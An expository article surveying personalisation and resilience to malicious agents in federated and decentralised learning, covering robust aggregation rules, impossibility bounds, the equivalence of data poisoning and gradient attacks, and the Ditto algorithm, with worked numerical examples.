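# Personalisation and Resilience to Malicious Agents in Distributed Learning

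## Personalised models, joint training and malicious agents

In distributed learning, many agents train machine learning models together without sharing their raw data. An agent can be a phone, hospital, bank or factory. The agents exchange model parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or gradients, which show how to change those numbers to reduce the error.

The agents' data differ, so a single model may fit some of them badly. Personalisation gives each agent a model fitted to its own data. Some agents may also be broken or hostile, and resilience means keeping the honest agents' error bounded whatever the others send. Both problems have a large literature, but researchers have mostly studied them separately. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024) still called resilience "largely understudied"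 in the personalised setting.

### Joint training with a server and over a network

In federated learning, a central server coordinates the agents. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes the standard protocol, federated averaging (FedAvg), as a loop. The server picks some agents at random and sends them the current model. Each agent takes a few steps of gradient descent on its own data and returns the updated model. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to agents with more data, and starts the next round from that average. At the end, every agent receives the same model and uses it independently.

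Decentralised learning has no server. The agents form a network, and each exchanges messages only with its neighbours. The basic algorithm here is distributed gradient descent, which Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics*, take as their starting point. At step $k$, agent $i$ updates its parameters $x_i$ by

$$x_i^{k+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j^k - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(x_i^k),$$

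where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$ (zero unless they are neighbours or the same agent), $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the error on agent $i$'s own data. The sum draws neighbouring models together, while the gradient draws each model towards its own agent's data. With a fixed step size the models settle near the common optimum without quite reaching it. Federated learning is the special case of a star-shaped network with the server at its centre. The shape of the network matters for resilience, because a server can compare many updates at once, whereas an agent on a sparse network has only a handful to compare.

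### What an agent gains from the others

Write $\mathcal{D}_i$ for the distribution from which agent $i$'s data come. The local risk of agent $i$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_i}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x), y)\big],$$

the average loss $\ell$ that a model $h_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ incurs on fresh data of the kind agent $i$ meets. No agent can compute this quantity. Agent $i$ has only $m_i$ samples, and the average loss on those samples, $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, stands in for the risk. Local training minimises $\mathcal{L}_i$ and ignores everybody else.

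When $m_i$ is small the stand-in is poor. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, put the trade-off into two bounds. With high probability, the locally trained model's risk exceeds the best achievable risk by at most the order of $\sqrt{d/m_i}$, where $d$ measures how rich the class of models is. A model trained on all $M$ samples of all agents does better on that term, which falls to $\sqrt{d/M}$, but it pays a second one:

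$$\sqrt{d/M} + \mathrm{disc}(\mathcal{D}_i, \mathcal{U}).$$

The discrepancy $\mathrm{disc}$ is the largest gap, over all models in the class, between the loss on agent $i$'s distribution and the loss on the pooled distribution $\mathcal{U}$. With 1,000 agents holding equal amounts of data, pooling shrinks the first term by a factor of about 32. Whether agent $i$ should join depends on whether the discrepancy eats up that gain. (These are upper bounds, so the comparison is a guide rather than a verdict.)

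Mansour and colleagues had in mind a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. A user supplies perhaps a few hundred samples and $d$ is in the millions, so the bound for local training is too loose to be useful. But a shared model completes "I live in the state of" with the same state for everyone.

A shared model minimises the average of the agents' losses, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$. How well it serves an individual agent depends on heterogeneity, and some kinds do much more harm than others. Bourgerie and colleagues give the example of a hospital in a polluted area, which records more respiratory disease than a hospital with clean air. One diagnostic model could still serve both. But if two hospitals apply different standards for diagnosing hypertension, the same blood pressure can carry different labels, and no single model can be right for both.

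Proofs usually measure heterogeneity through gradients. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of honest agents and $\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}$ their average loss. Write $g_i(\theta)$ for the gradient of agent $i$'s loss and $\bar g(\theta)$ for the average of these gradients over the honest agents. The common assumption is that for some number $G$ and every $\theta$,

$$\underset{i\in\mathcal{H}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\|g_i(\theta) - \bar g(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2.$$

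This condition is stronger than it looks. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that it fails even for least-squares regression with two agents that hold one data point each, because the gap between the two gradients grows without limit as $\theta$ grows. They replace the condition's right-hand side with $G^2 + B^2\|\bar g(\theta)\|^2$, which allows the agents' gradients to differ more when the average gradient is large.

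### Four ways to personalise

Most of the algorithms with guarantees against malicious agents build on one of four designs.

- An agent can mix objectives: it minimises $(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_i + \lambda\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}$, where the collaboration weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 (local training) to 1 (a shared model). Allouah and colleagues use this form, while in the data-mixing scheme of Mansour and colleagues $\lambda$ is the weight on the agent's own data.
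- An agent can train its own model under a penalty for straying from a shared model $w$, minimising $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta_i - w\|^2$ with pull strength $\rho$. *Ditto* and *pFedMe* are the best-known methods of this kind, and *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) describes their shared model as an anchor.
- Similar agents can form groups, with one model per group. In Mansour and colleagues' version each agent joins the group whose model has the lowest loss on that agent's data, so that one group for everybody gives a shared model and one group per agent gives local training.
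- Agents can share only part of the model, typically the layers that turn raw input into features, and keep the output layer private. *FedRep*, which *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* (2026) cites as an example, trains a common representation and a separate classifier for each agent.

### What malicious agents can do

Only the agent itself sees its data, so no one else can check an update against the data it supposedly came from. The standard threat model assumes that $f$ of the $n$ agents are malicious, or "Byzantine" in distributed computing. These agents may send anything, and the others do not know which agents they are. An agent counts as malicious whether the cause is a software bug, a broken machine, corrupted data or a deliberate attacker. Theorems assume $f < n/2$, because no algorithm can offer a general guarantee once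 half the agents are malicious.

Data poisoning is a narrower threat than arbitrary messages. The agent follows the algorithm but uses corrupted samples, for example with the labels swapped, so it can send only messages that some dataset could have produced. A defence against arbitrary messages therefore covers data poisoning too. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger, are harder to classify. The model can stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so a theorem that bounds the honest agents' average error may not rule one out.

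Honest outliers are agents that follow the algorithm but have unusual data. Ballotta and colleagues treat agents with poor training data, like attackers, as sources of disruption from which resilience should protect the other agents. That makes sense when the aim is a model for the majority, but much less sense under personalisation, where a hospital with unusual patients has the same claim to a good model as any other and may have joined because its patients are unusual.

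Experimenters cannot try every possible message, so they run a small set of standard attacks. In sign flipping, malicious agents send updates that point opposite to the honest direction. In ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), they apply a small, consistent shift that stays within the natural spread of honest updates. In Mimic, they copy an honest agent's updates instead of sending false values, which gives that agent's data far too much weight.

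A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 17 agents, 4 of them malicious, on very heterogeneous data. A defence named Krum reached 87% accuracy under the Mimic attack but only 10% under ALIE, the same as guessing among ten digits. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for such tests, therefore report the worst result over all the attacks in a run. That figure still somewhat overstates how well the defence works, because it uses the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, and knowing when to stop in practice would require clean test data. It also covers only the attacks included in the run.

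### Robust aggregation on five numbers

Suppose five agents each report one number. The four honest agents report 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the honest average is 3. The fifth agent reports 1,000. The plain average of all five numbers is 202.4, and the fifth agent could have made it any value by reporting a different number.

A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a statistic that a minority of agents can shift less. The trimmed mean sorts the inputs, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. With $f = 1$, it drops 1 and 1,000 and returns the average of 2, 3 and 6, about 3.67. If the fifth agent reports −1,000 instead, the rule drops −1,000 and 6 and returns 2. Whatever the fifth agent sends, the result stays between 2 and 3.67. For models with many parameters, the rule trims and averages each parameter separately.

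In the second case, the rule discarded the 6, which came from an honest agent. This is a small example of the outlier problem. González and colleagues warn that when data are very heterogeneous, robust rules discard honest updates in the same way, and training suffers.

To compare rules, Allouah and colleagues introduced $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. A rule $F$ has this property if, for any inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

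$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. In words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest inputs. The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because any $n-f$ of the agents might be the honest ones. In the example the honest spread is 3.5 and the largest squared error that the fifth agent can cause is 1. The proven coefficient for the trimmed mean is $\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\big)$, or about 2.7 here, which would permit a squared error of 9.3. The theorem is cautious, as worst-case theorems tend to be.

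The right-hand side is zero when the honest agents agree perfectly, so malicious agents can do no damage. Otherwise, some error can remain however long training runs, because no rule can have $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$.

Several popular rules are far from that floor. Their $\kappa$ stays above a constant even when malicious agents are a tiny minority. Nearest-neighbour mixing, the main proposal of *Fixing by Mixing*, is a step that comes before the rule. It replaces every input with the average of its $n-f$ nearest inputs, itself included, and then hands the mixed inputs to the rule. If the rule had coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has a coefficient of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$, which shrinks as the malicious share shrinks. Putting 5 malicious agents among 100 into the formulas of Allouah and colleagues gives these bounds, against a floor of 0.06:

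| Rule | Output | Proven κ | Proven κ after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | average after dropping extremes | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Coordinate-wise median | middle value of each parameter | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Geometric median | point with the least total distance to all inputs | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Krum | the input closest to its own neighbours | 6.3 | 3.1 |

The benefit grows as attackers become rarer. With 1 malicious agent in 100, the bound for the geometric median falls from 4.1 to 0.41. The trimmed mean already had a coefficient of order $f/n$, and its proven bound gets slightly worse.

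In the example with five numbers, mixing works very well against an extreme lie. When the fifth agent reports 1,000, the four honest inputs all become 3, and the trimmed mean returns exactly 3. If it reports 0.5 instead, the agents at 1, 2 and 3 count it among their nearest neighbours in place of the 6. Their inputs all become 1.625, and so does the final result, whereas the trimmed mean alone would have returned 2. So mixing does not help against every lie, and here a lie close to the honest values does more harm than an extreme one, which is the idea behind ALIE.

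Experiments favoured mixing more clearly than the bounds do. In the digit test of 2023, the trimmed mean's worst accuracy over five attacks was 27% without mixing and 79% with it, compared with 98% when there were no malicious agents. Later results were less favourable. González and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with both mixing and a cap on the size of updates, using highly heterogeneous data with 10 honest and 2 malicious agents. It held up against a tuned version of ALIE, but its performance suffered under the other two attacks they tried.

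### Two different targets

All of this machinery aims at the honest average. Allouah and colleagues, in *Robust Distributed Learning*, define an algorithm as $(f,\varepsilon)$-resilient if its output $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

despite $f$ malicious agents. The definition concerns one model and its average loss over the honest agents. Ballotta and colleagues state their resilience problem in the same spirit, with the requirement that all honest agents end up with equal parameters, and they state personalisation as a separate problem.

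An agent's own optimum can be far from the honest average. Suppose the four honest numbers from before are the true means of the four agents' distributions, and each agent is trying to learn its own mean. A flawless defence against attackers recovers the honest average, 3, which is exactly right for the agent whose mean is 3 but gives the agent whose mean is 6 a squared error of 9. If that second agent had instead averaged $m$ of its own samples, each with variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared error would have been $\sigma^2/m$. With a variance of 90, eleven samples are enough to bring its expected error below 9.

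Resilience on its own is easy to get for a personal model, because local training is immune to other agents. It also gives up everything that the others could have contributed. What would justify collaboration is a gain over local training that survives attack. Write $\hat\theta_i$ for the model that agent $i$ obtains by collaborating and $\hat\theta_i^{\,\mathrm{loc}}$ for the one it would have trained alone. The question is whether an algorithm can guarantee

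$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}_i(\hat\theta_i)\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}_i(\hat\theta_i^{\,\mathrm{loc}})\big] \quad \text{for every honest agent } i,$$

whatever the $f$ malicious agents send, and without knowing which agents they are.

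## Impossibility proofs: honest differences that look like attacks

An honest agent with unusual data can send the same messages as an attacker. This is the main reason to expect personalisation to conflict with resilience, because the agents with the most to gain from their own model are also the most likely to be misclassified as attackers.

### Two situations with the same messages

Seven of ten agents report 0 and the other three report 1. The average over honest agents is 0.3 if all ten are honest, and 0 if the three that reported 1 are malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any aggregation rule returns the same output $x$. The distances from $x$ to 0 and from $x$ to 0.3 add up to at least 0.3, so the rule errs by at least 0.15 in one of the two cases. Randomising the output does not help, because the same inequality holds for the expected distances.

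Knowing how many agents are malicious doesn't help either. Suppose the server knows that exactly three are malicious. The honest agents may be the seven that reported 0, with an average of 0. Or they may be the three that reported 1 and four of those that reported 0, with an average of 3/7, or about 0.43. Any rule errs by at least 0.21 in one of these cases.

This example gives the lower bound of $f/(n-2f)$ on the robustness coefficient κ. A rule with a finite κ must return the honest agents' shared value whenever they agree, so it must return 0 here. If the honest average is 3/7, the squared error is 9/49, while the variance of the honest inputs is 12/49. The ratio is 3/4, which is $f/(n-2f)$ for $f=3$ and $n=10$.

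Further rounds of training provide no new information if the malicious agents keep behaving as honest agents with the value 1 would. Digital signatures prove who sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. A server with its own copy of the training data could tell which agents are honest, but in federated learning the data stay with the agents.

### The lower bound for a shared model

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem about training. They measure heterogeneity by $G$, where $G^2$ is the limit on the spread of the honest agents' gradients. They also assume that each honest loss is smooth and curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola $\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$, for some $\mu > 0$. For any algorithm, there are then loss functions that meet these conditions and on which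 the algorithm's output $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(\hat\theta)\big] - \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(\theta) \;\ge\; c\,\frac{f}{n}\,\frac{G^2}{\mu},$$

where $c$ is a constant.

The proof uses a model with a single parameter, $\theta$. A group of $f$ of the $n$ agents, a share $q = f/n$, behaves as if each had the loss $\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2 - \frac{G}{\sqrt q}\theta$. The other agents have the loss $\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$.

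1. If everybody is honest, the average loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2 - G\sqrt q\,\theta$, with its minimum at $G\sqrt q/\mu$. The gradients have a variance of $(1-q)G^2$, which is within the limit.
2. If the group of $f$ agents is malicious, the honest average is $\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$, with its minimum at 0.
3. The messages are identical at every $\theta$, so the algorithm returns the same output in both cases. That output lies at least $G\sqrt q/(2\mu)$ from one of the two minima.
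4. On a parabola with curvature $\mu$, this distance costs at least $\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{8\mu}$ in excess loss. (The paper's appendix has 4 in place of 8, a slip that leaves the order unchanged.)

The ten reported numbers are a special case, with $\mu = 1$ and $G^2 = 0.3$. The formula gives 0.01125, which is the loss $\frac12\theta^2$ at distance 0.15.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds or the amount of data. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that training with a suitable robust aggregation rule reduces the squared gradient to the order of $(f/n)G^2$, so only the constant can be improved. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining error to using one model for all agents, and remove the heterogeneity term by letting each agent keep its own output layer.

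The limit also disappears for a shared model if all the honest agents have the same optimum. Karimireddy and colleagues replace $G^2$ in the heterogeneity condition with $B^2\|\bar g(\theta)\|^2$, where $\bar g$ is the average honest gradient. At the minimum of the average honest loss, $\bar g$ is zero, so every honest agent's gradient must be zero. As training approaches that point, the honest gradients become nearly equal and an attacker's messages stand out. If the malicious share is small enough relative to $1/B^2$, the error goes to zero.

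According to the paper, this condition is typical of overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit all the honest data at once. That is plausible for agents that differ only in their inputs. But the condition fails for the two hospitals with different standards for diagnosing hypertension, however many parameters the model has. So the exception mostly covers agents that have little need for separate models.

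Defences can also do harm when there is no attacker. In an early experiment, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest agents. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the agents held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, against 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. The models trained with these three rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. With the same data spread evenly over the agents, all of them exceeded 97%.

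That loss was avoidable, unlike the error in the theorem. A rule that clips each update to a maximum distance from a reference point kept the full 98.8%. The paper's "bucketing", which averages updates in random pairs before applying a rule, raised the other three rules to between 93% and 97%. Nearest-neighbour mixing, a later method, has the same aim.

### Losing to fewer than half of the agents

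With $G$ alone, the theory permits some guarantee as long as malicious agents are fewer than half. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues showed that this threshold, called the breakdown point, is too optimistic under their broader condition, which limits the spread of the honest gradients to $G^2 + B^2\|\bar g(\theta)\|^2$. Here $B$ measures how fast the disagreement between honest agents can grow as the model moves away from the honest optimum. For $G > 0$, an algorithm can be $(f,\varepsilon)$-resilient on all smooth, strongly convex problems of this kind only if

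$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

When $B = 0$, the threshold is the usual one half and the error is of order $(f/n)G^2$. The table shows how both change as $B$ grows. Its last column gives the factor that multiplies $G^2/(8\mu)$ when 10 of 100 agents are malicious.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Factor in the error bound |
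|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.17 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 11.1% | 1 |
| 8 | 10% | no finite bound |

The proof again uses two situations with identical messages, but now most agents are almost indifferent. One group of $f$ agents has the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta - z\|^2$ and wants the model to be at $z$. Another group of $f$ agents has the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ and wants it at 0. The remaining $n-2f$ agents have the loss $\frac{1}{2K}\|\theta\|^2$, which is nearly flat when $K$ is large. If the group that wants 0 is malicious, the honest optimum is close to $z$, because the almost indifferent agents hardly affect it, and if the group that wants $z$ is malicious, the honest optimum is exactly 0. Neither of the groups with a strong preference outnumbers the other.

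The heterogeneity condition limits how flat the majority's losses can be. If the flat losses contribute almost no gradient, a share $p = f/(n-f)$ of the honest agents supplies nearly all of it. The variance of the honest gradients is then about $(1-p)/p = (n-2f)/f$ times the squared average gradient. The condition permits this variance for every $K$ if $B^2 \ge (n-2f)/f$, which rearranges to $f/n \ge 1/(2+B^2)$. In that case Allouah and colleagues let $K$ grow and move $z$ further away with it, so the error has no upper limit.

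This result concerns the worst problem in a class. The same datasets can satisfy the condition with many pairs $(G,B)$, since a larger $G$ often allows a smaller $B$. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$ is always enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest agent's loss and $\mu$ now refers to the honest average. If $L_{\max}/\mu = 10$, this value of $B$ gives a breakdown point of 1/21, or just under 5%. But the data may allow a far smaller $B$, so the result doesn't imply that every algorithm will fail on such data when 5% of agents are attackers.

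The defences did fail early in practice. In a test with handwritten digits, ten honest agents each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious agents flipped the signs of their updates. The model was a logistic regression. All four defences, each combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed when around a quarter of the agents were malicious. The failure point is described as just above a quarter in the main text and "even before" a quarter in the appendix. These differ by about one agent, since adding the fourth attacker raises the malicious share from 23% to 29%.

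The experiment is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm it. Sign flipping is much cruder than the impersonation in the proof. The rules may also break down at a smaller malicious share than the best possible algorithm would, because the matching guarantee for robust gradient descent requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$ and the known rules have a κ above the lower bound. The guarantee also multiplies the rate of convergence by $1-\kappa B^2$, and whether any algorithm can avoid this slowdown is an open question.

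### Turning a gradient attack into poisoned data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, in a broad class of personalised systems, limiting malicious agents to tampering with the data does very little to get around these results. Trusted software on each device could impose this limit by computing the updates itself.

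Their systems use a penalty to hold each personal model $\theta_i$ near a shared model $w$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + \sum_i \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta_i - w\|^2$$

over all the personal models and $w$ together. Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is a sum over agent $i$'s data points instead of an average, so an agent with more data holds its personal model more firmly in place. The server never receives $\theta_i$. It receives only the gradient of agent $i$'s penalty with respect to $w$, which is $\rho(w-\theta_i)$.

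The result depends on a guarantee called local PAC\* learning, which means that an honest agent that supplies enough data will, with high probability, get a model close to the one it prefers. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk means that the definition ignores how much computation is needed. Suppose each honest agent has a preferred model $\theta_i^\dagger$ and labels its data accordingly, perhaps with noise. The system is locally PAC\* learning if, for any datasets of the other agents and any tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a number $I$ such that honest agents with at least $I$ data points each obtain a model $\theta_i$ with $\|\theta_i - \theta_i^\dagger\| \le \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

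Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this property for linear and logistic regression, provided the inputs vary in every direction. Deep networks generally lack it, because swapping neurons changes a network's parameters without changing its output. The theory can still apply to a network's last layer when the earlier layers are fixed.

Now let an attacker send a series of false gradients that settles down to a limit $g$ and brings the shared model to a target $w^\dagger$. When every agent's loss is convex and the step size is constant, the attacker can reach the same target with data alone:

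1. The attacker computes a fixed personal model that would produce the same limiting gradient. With the squared penalty this is $w^\dagger - g/\rho$.
2. It takes many random inputs and labels them as that model would.
3. It then follows the algorithm faithfully. By the local PAC\* property, training gives the attacker a personal model as close as it likes to the one it chose in step 1.
4. A continuity argument shows that the shared model ends up arbitrarily close to $w^\dagger$.

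Conversely, data poisoning is a form of gradient attack, since an agent that computes honestly on poisoned data sends a particular series of gradients. Honest agents join the system because they are assured that enough data will get them their preferred model, but the same guarantee lets an attacker install a model of its choosing.

This gives a single agent a lot of control over the shared model. Suppose nine honest agents have ample data, six with an optimum of 0 and three with an optimum of 1, and a tenth agent wants the shared model to be 5. With the squared penalty, the shared model is the average of all ten personal models, so the tenth agent needs a personal model of 47, because $(3+47)/10 = 5$. It can get this model by supplying enough data with an average of 47.

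For linear regression, an attacker can hit any target exactly with one data point. That point's input must grow in proportion to the number of agents, and its label must grow with the square of that number, so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the attack over many data points with ordinary inputs. In an experiment with handwritten digits, one attacker sent false gradients to make the shared model label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. There were ten honest agents with 6,000 images each. The attack succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance but failed when it was the unsquared distance, which caps each agent's influence.

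However, no penalty can remove the underlying limit. Suppose $f$ of the $n$ agents are malicious. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest agents' preferred models. They ask for a constant $C$ such that, with enough honest data, this distance is at most $C$ times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models, up to a small tolerance, whatever datasets the malicious agents supply. They prove that no algorithm achieves this with $f \ge n/2$, or with $C < f/(n-f)$. For ten agents, three of them malicious, $C$ must be at least 3/7. In the earlier example of seven zeros and three ones, the output must be 0 because the ones may all be malicious, in which case the honest agents all agree on 0. But if three of the zeros are malicious instead, the honest average is 3/7. The malicious agents can cause this error using only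 datasets that honest agents could have had.

Checking computations therefore doesn't solve the problem, and discarding unusual datasets can exclude honest users. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where sincere users disagree about which words are abusive. Much of the earlier theory assumed that honest agents would all label the same input alike, so a dataset with different labels was evidence of error or attack. Without that assumption, an attacker can always claim to hold a minority opinion, and a filter that rejects such claims will also silence people who really hold one.

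### How much of this applies to personal models

These lower bounds all concern the honest average, and the proofs do not carry over to an agent's own optimum. Every honest agent among the seven that reported 0 has its optimum at 0, whether or not the other three are malicious, and any honest agent that reported 1 has its optimum at 1. If each report is exact, each agent can keep its own number and have no error.

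The shared classifier broke down in the digit test in which every honest agent held a single digit. That failure is also not evidence about personal models, because an agent that only sees sevens, and whose model is judged on sevens, can reach perfect accuracy with a model that always answers "seven".

The local PAC\* property is already a positive result for the personal target, because an honest agent with enough data recovers its preferred model even when attackers have captured the shared one. But the amount of data it needs depends on the attackers' data. For example, if an agent estimates a mean of 0 from 100 samples with a squared loss and a pull strength of 1, its personal model ends up $1/101$ of the way from its own sample average to the shared model. An attacker who puts the shared model at 5 shifts the personal model by about 0.05. If the attacker puts it at 5,000, the shift is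 about 50, and the agent would need some 100,000 samples to reduce it to 0.05. The guarantee holds because the agent's own data eventually outweigh everything else, but by then the agent hardly needs the other agents.

It is harder to determine what an agent with few samples can safely learn from the others. The argument from identical messages applies here in a different form. If an eleventh agent joins the ten with 16 noisy samples of variance 4, its sample average has a standard deviation of 0.5, so local training has an expected squared error of 0.25. Suppose its true mean is either 0, in which case the seven agents are its peers and the three may be malicious, or 1, in which case the three are its honest peers and the seven are honest but different. The ten agents send the same messages in both cases, so the eleventh agent can use only its own samples to decide which group to trust.

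Suppose the agent adopts whichever reported number is closer to its sample average. With normally distributed noise, it picks the wrong one 16% of the time, so its expected squared error is 0.16. That beats local training, though perfect knowledge of its peers would bring the error to zero. No method can get the expected squared error below about 0.04 in both cases, because in at least one of them the estimate is closer to the wrong number at least 16% of the time, and is then off by at least 0.5. If the agent's mean is 1, a defence that follows the majority does far worse. The median of the reports is 0, which gives a squared error of 1, four times that of local training.

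Malicious agents make the choice harder by posing as peers. Suppose the eleventh agent has a mean of 1 and 100 samples, so that local training has an expected squared error of 0.04. Of the other ten agents, five honestly report 0, two honestly report 1, and three malicious agents report 0.5. Picking the closest number would give an error of about 0.006 without the false reports and about 0.026 with them, which removes most of the gain over local training. If the agent trusted the larger of the two groups nearest to it, it would adopt 0.5, because the malicious agents outnumber its real peers even though they are only three of the eleven agents. Its squared error would then be 0.25, about six times that of training alone.

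The usual assumption that most agents are honest does little to protect an honest minority, because most of the other honest agents may be the wrong ones to follow. Members of the minority have to use their own samples to decide whom to trust, and the fewer samples they have, the less reliable that decision is. An agent can limit the damage by choosing a small collaboration weight λ, but that also limits what it gains from its real peers.

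## Guarantees for personal models held near a shared one

An agent that cannot tell honest peers from malicious ones can still limit how much the others change its model. One way is to train a personal model with a penalty on its distance from a shared one. Li, Hu and colleagues argued in *Ditto* (2020) that this design both resists attackers and gives unusual agents better models, two aims that conflict when all agents use the same model.

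### How Ditto trains two models

In Ditto, agent $i$ solves

$$\min_{\theta_i}\; \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta_i - w^*\|^2, \qquad\text{where } w^* = \arg\min_w \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \mathcal{L}_j(w).$$

Ditto's objective has two levels because the shared model $w^*$ is the solution to a separate problem that does not involve the personal models. In the systems that Farhadkhani and colleagues studied, by contrast, the shared and personal models are fitted together. With $\rho = 0$, Ditto reduces to local training, and as $\rho$ grows, every personal model approaches the shared one.

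The algorithm works on both levels in every round:

1. The server picks some agents at random and sends them the current shared model $w$.
2. Each of these agents takes a few gradient steps from $w$ on its own data, as in federated averaging.
3. It then takes a few steps on its personal model, $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i) + \rho(\theta_i - w)\big)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
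4. It returns only the change to its copy of the shared model, and the server averages these changes.

The personal model never leaves the agent, so Ditto needs no more communication than federated averaging. The server can also replace the average in step 4 with a robust aggregation rule without changing anything else.

Li and colleagues prove that if the losses are smooth and strongly convex and the shared model converges to $w^*$, then the personal models converge to their own optima at the same rate, up to a constant. This guarantee covers only optimisation, so if attackers have moved $w^*$, the personal models still converge, but to the wrong solutions.

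When 20% of agents sent heavily scaled malicious updates to neural networks, training the shared and personal models side by side gave better personal models than finishing the shared model and then fine-tuning it. Li and colleagues suggest that the personal models benefit from the early rounds, before the attack has ruined the shared model.

### Why fairness and robustness compete

Li and colleagues call a model fair if its performance varies little across the honest agents, and robust if its average accuracy on those agents stays high under attack. Fairness methods give extra weight to agents with a high loss, since the model serves them worst. But an agent with corrupted data also has a high loss. In a test on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, a fifth of the agents trained on random labels. The accuracy of TERM, a fairness method, fell from 90.9% to 75.1%, while that of an ordinary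 shared model fell only from 91.1% to 89.7%.

Robust rules have the opposite fault of discarding or shrinking the updates of honest outliers. The shared model then stops learning from such an agent, so the agent's loss stays high, its later updates remain unusual, and the rule keeps discarding them.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between agents. One of the datasets came from 23 vehicles, each treated as an agent. When half of them had corrupted labels, a shared model trained with multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to their neighbours, had an average accuracy of 83.9% on the honest vehicles, compared with 84.0% for local training. But the standard deviation across vehicles was 20 percentage points with multi-Krum and 9 with local training. Ditto had an average accuracy of 82.7% and a standard deviation of 8 points.

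An error in the shared model affects a personal model less, because the personal model always uses the agent's own data too. In the example with five numbers, the trimmed mean returned 2 instead of the honest average of 3, which raises the shared model's squared error from 9 to 16 for the agent whose true mean is 6. If that agent knows its own mean exactly and holds its model near the shared value with $\rho = 0.25$, its personal model's squared error rises only from 0.36 to 0.64.

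### The penalty damps an attack but does not bound it

Suppose an agent's own estimate is 2 and the shared value is $w$. With the loss $\frac12(\theta-2)^2$, the personal model is

$$\theta = \frac{2+\rho w}{1+\rho}.$$

If an attack moves $w$ from 0 to 10, the personal model moves from 1.6 to 3.6 at $\rho = 0.25$, and from 1 to 6 at $\rho = 1$. A smaller $\rho$ passes on less of the shift in $w$, here 20% instead of 50%, but the personal model's shift still grows without limit as the attackers push $w$ further away.

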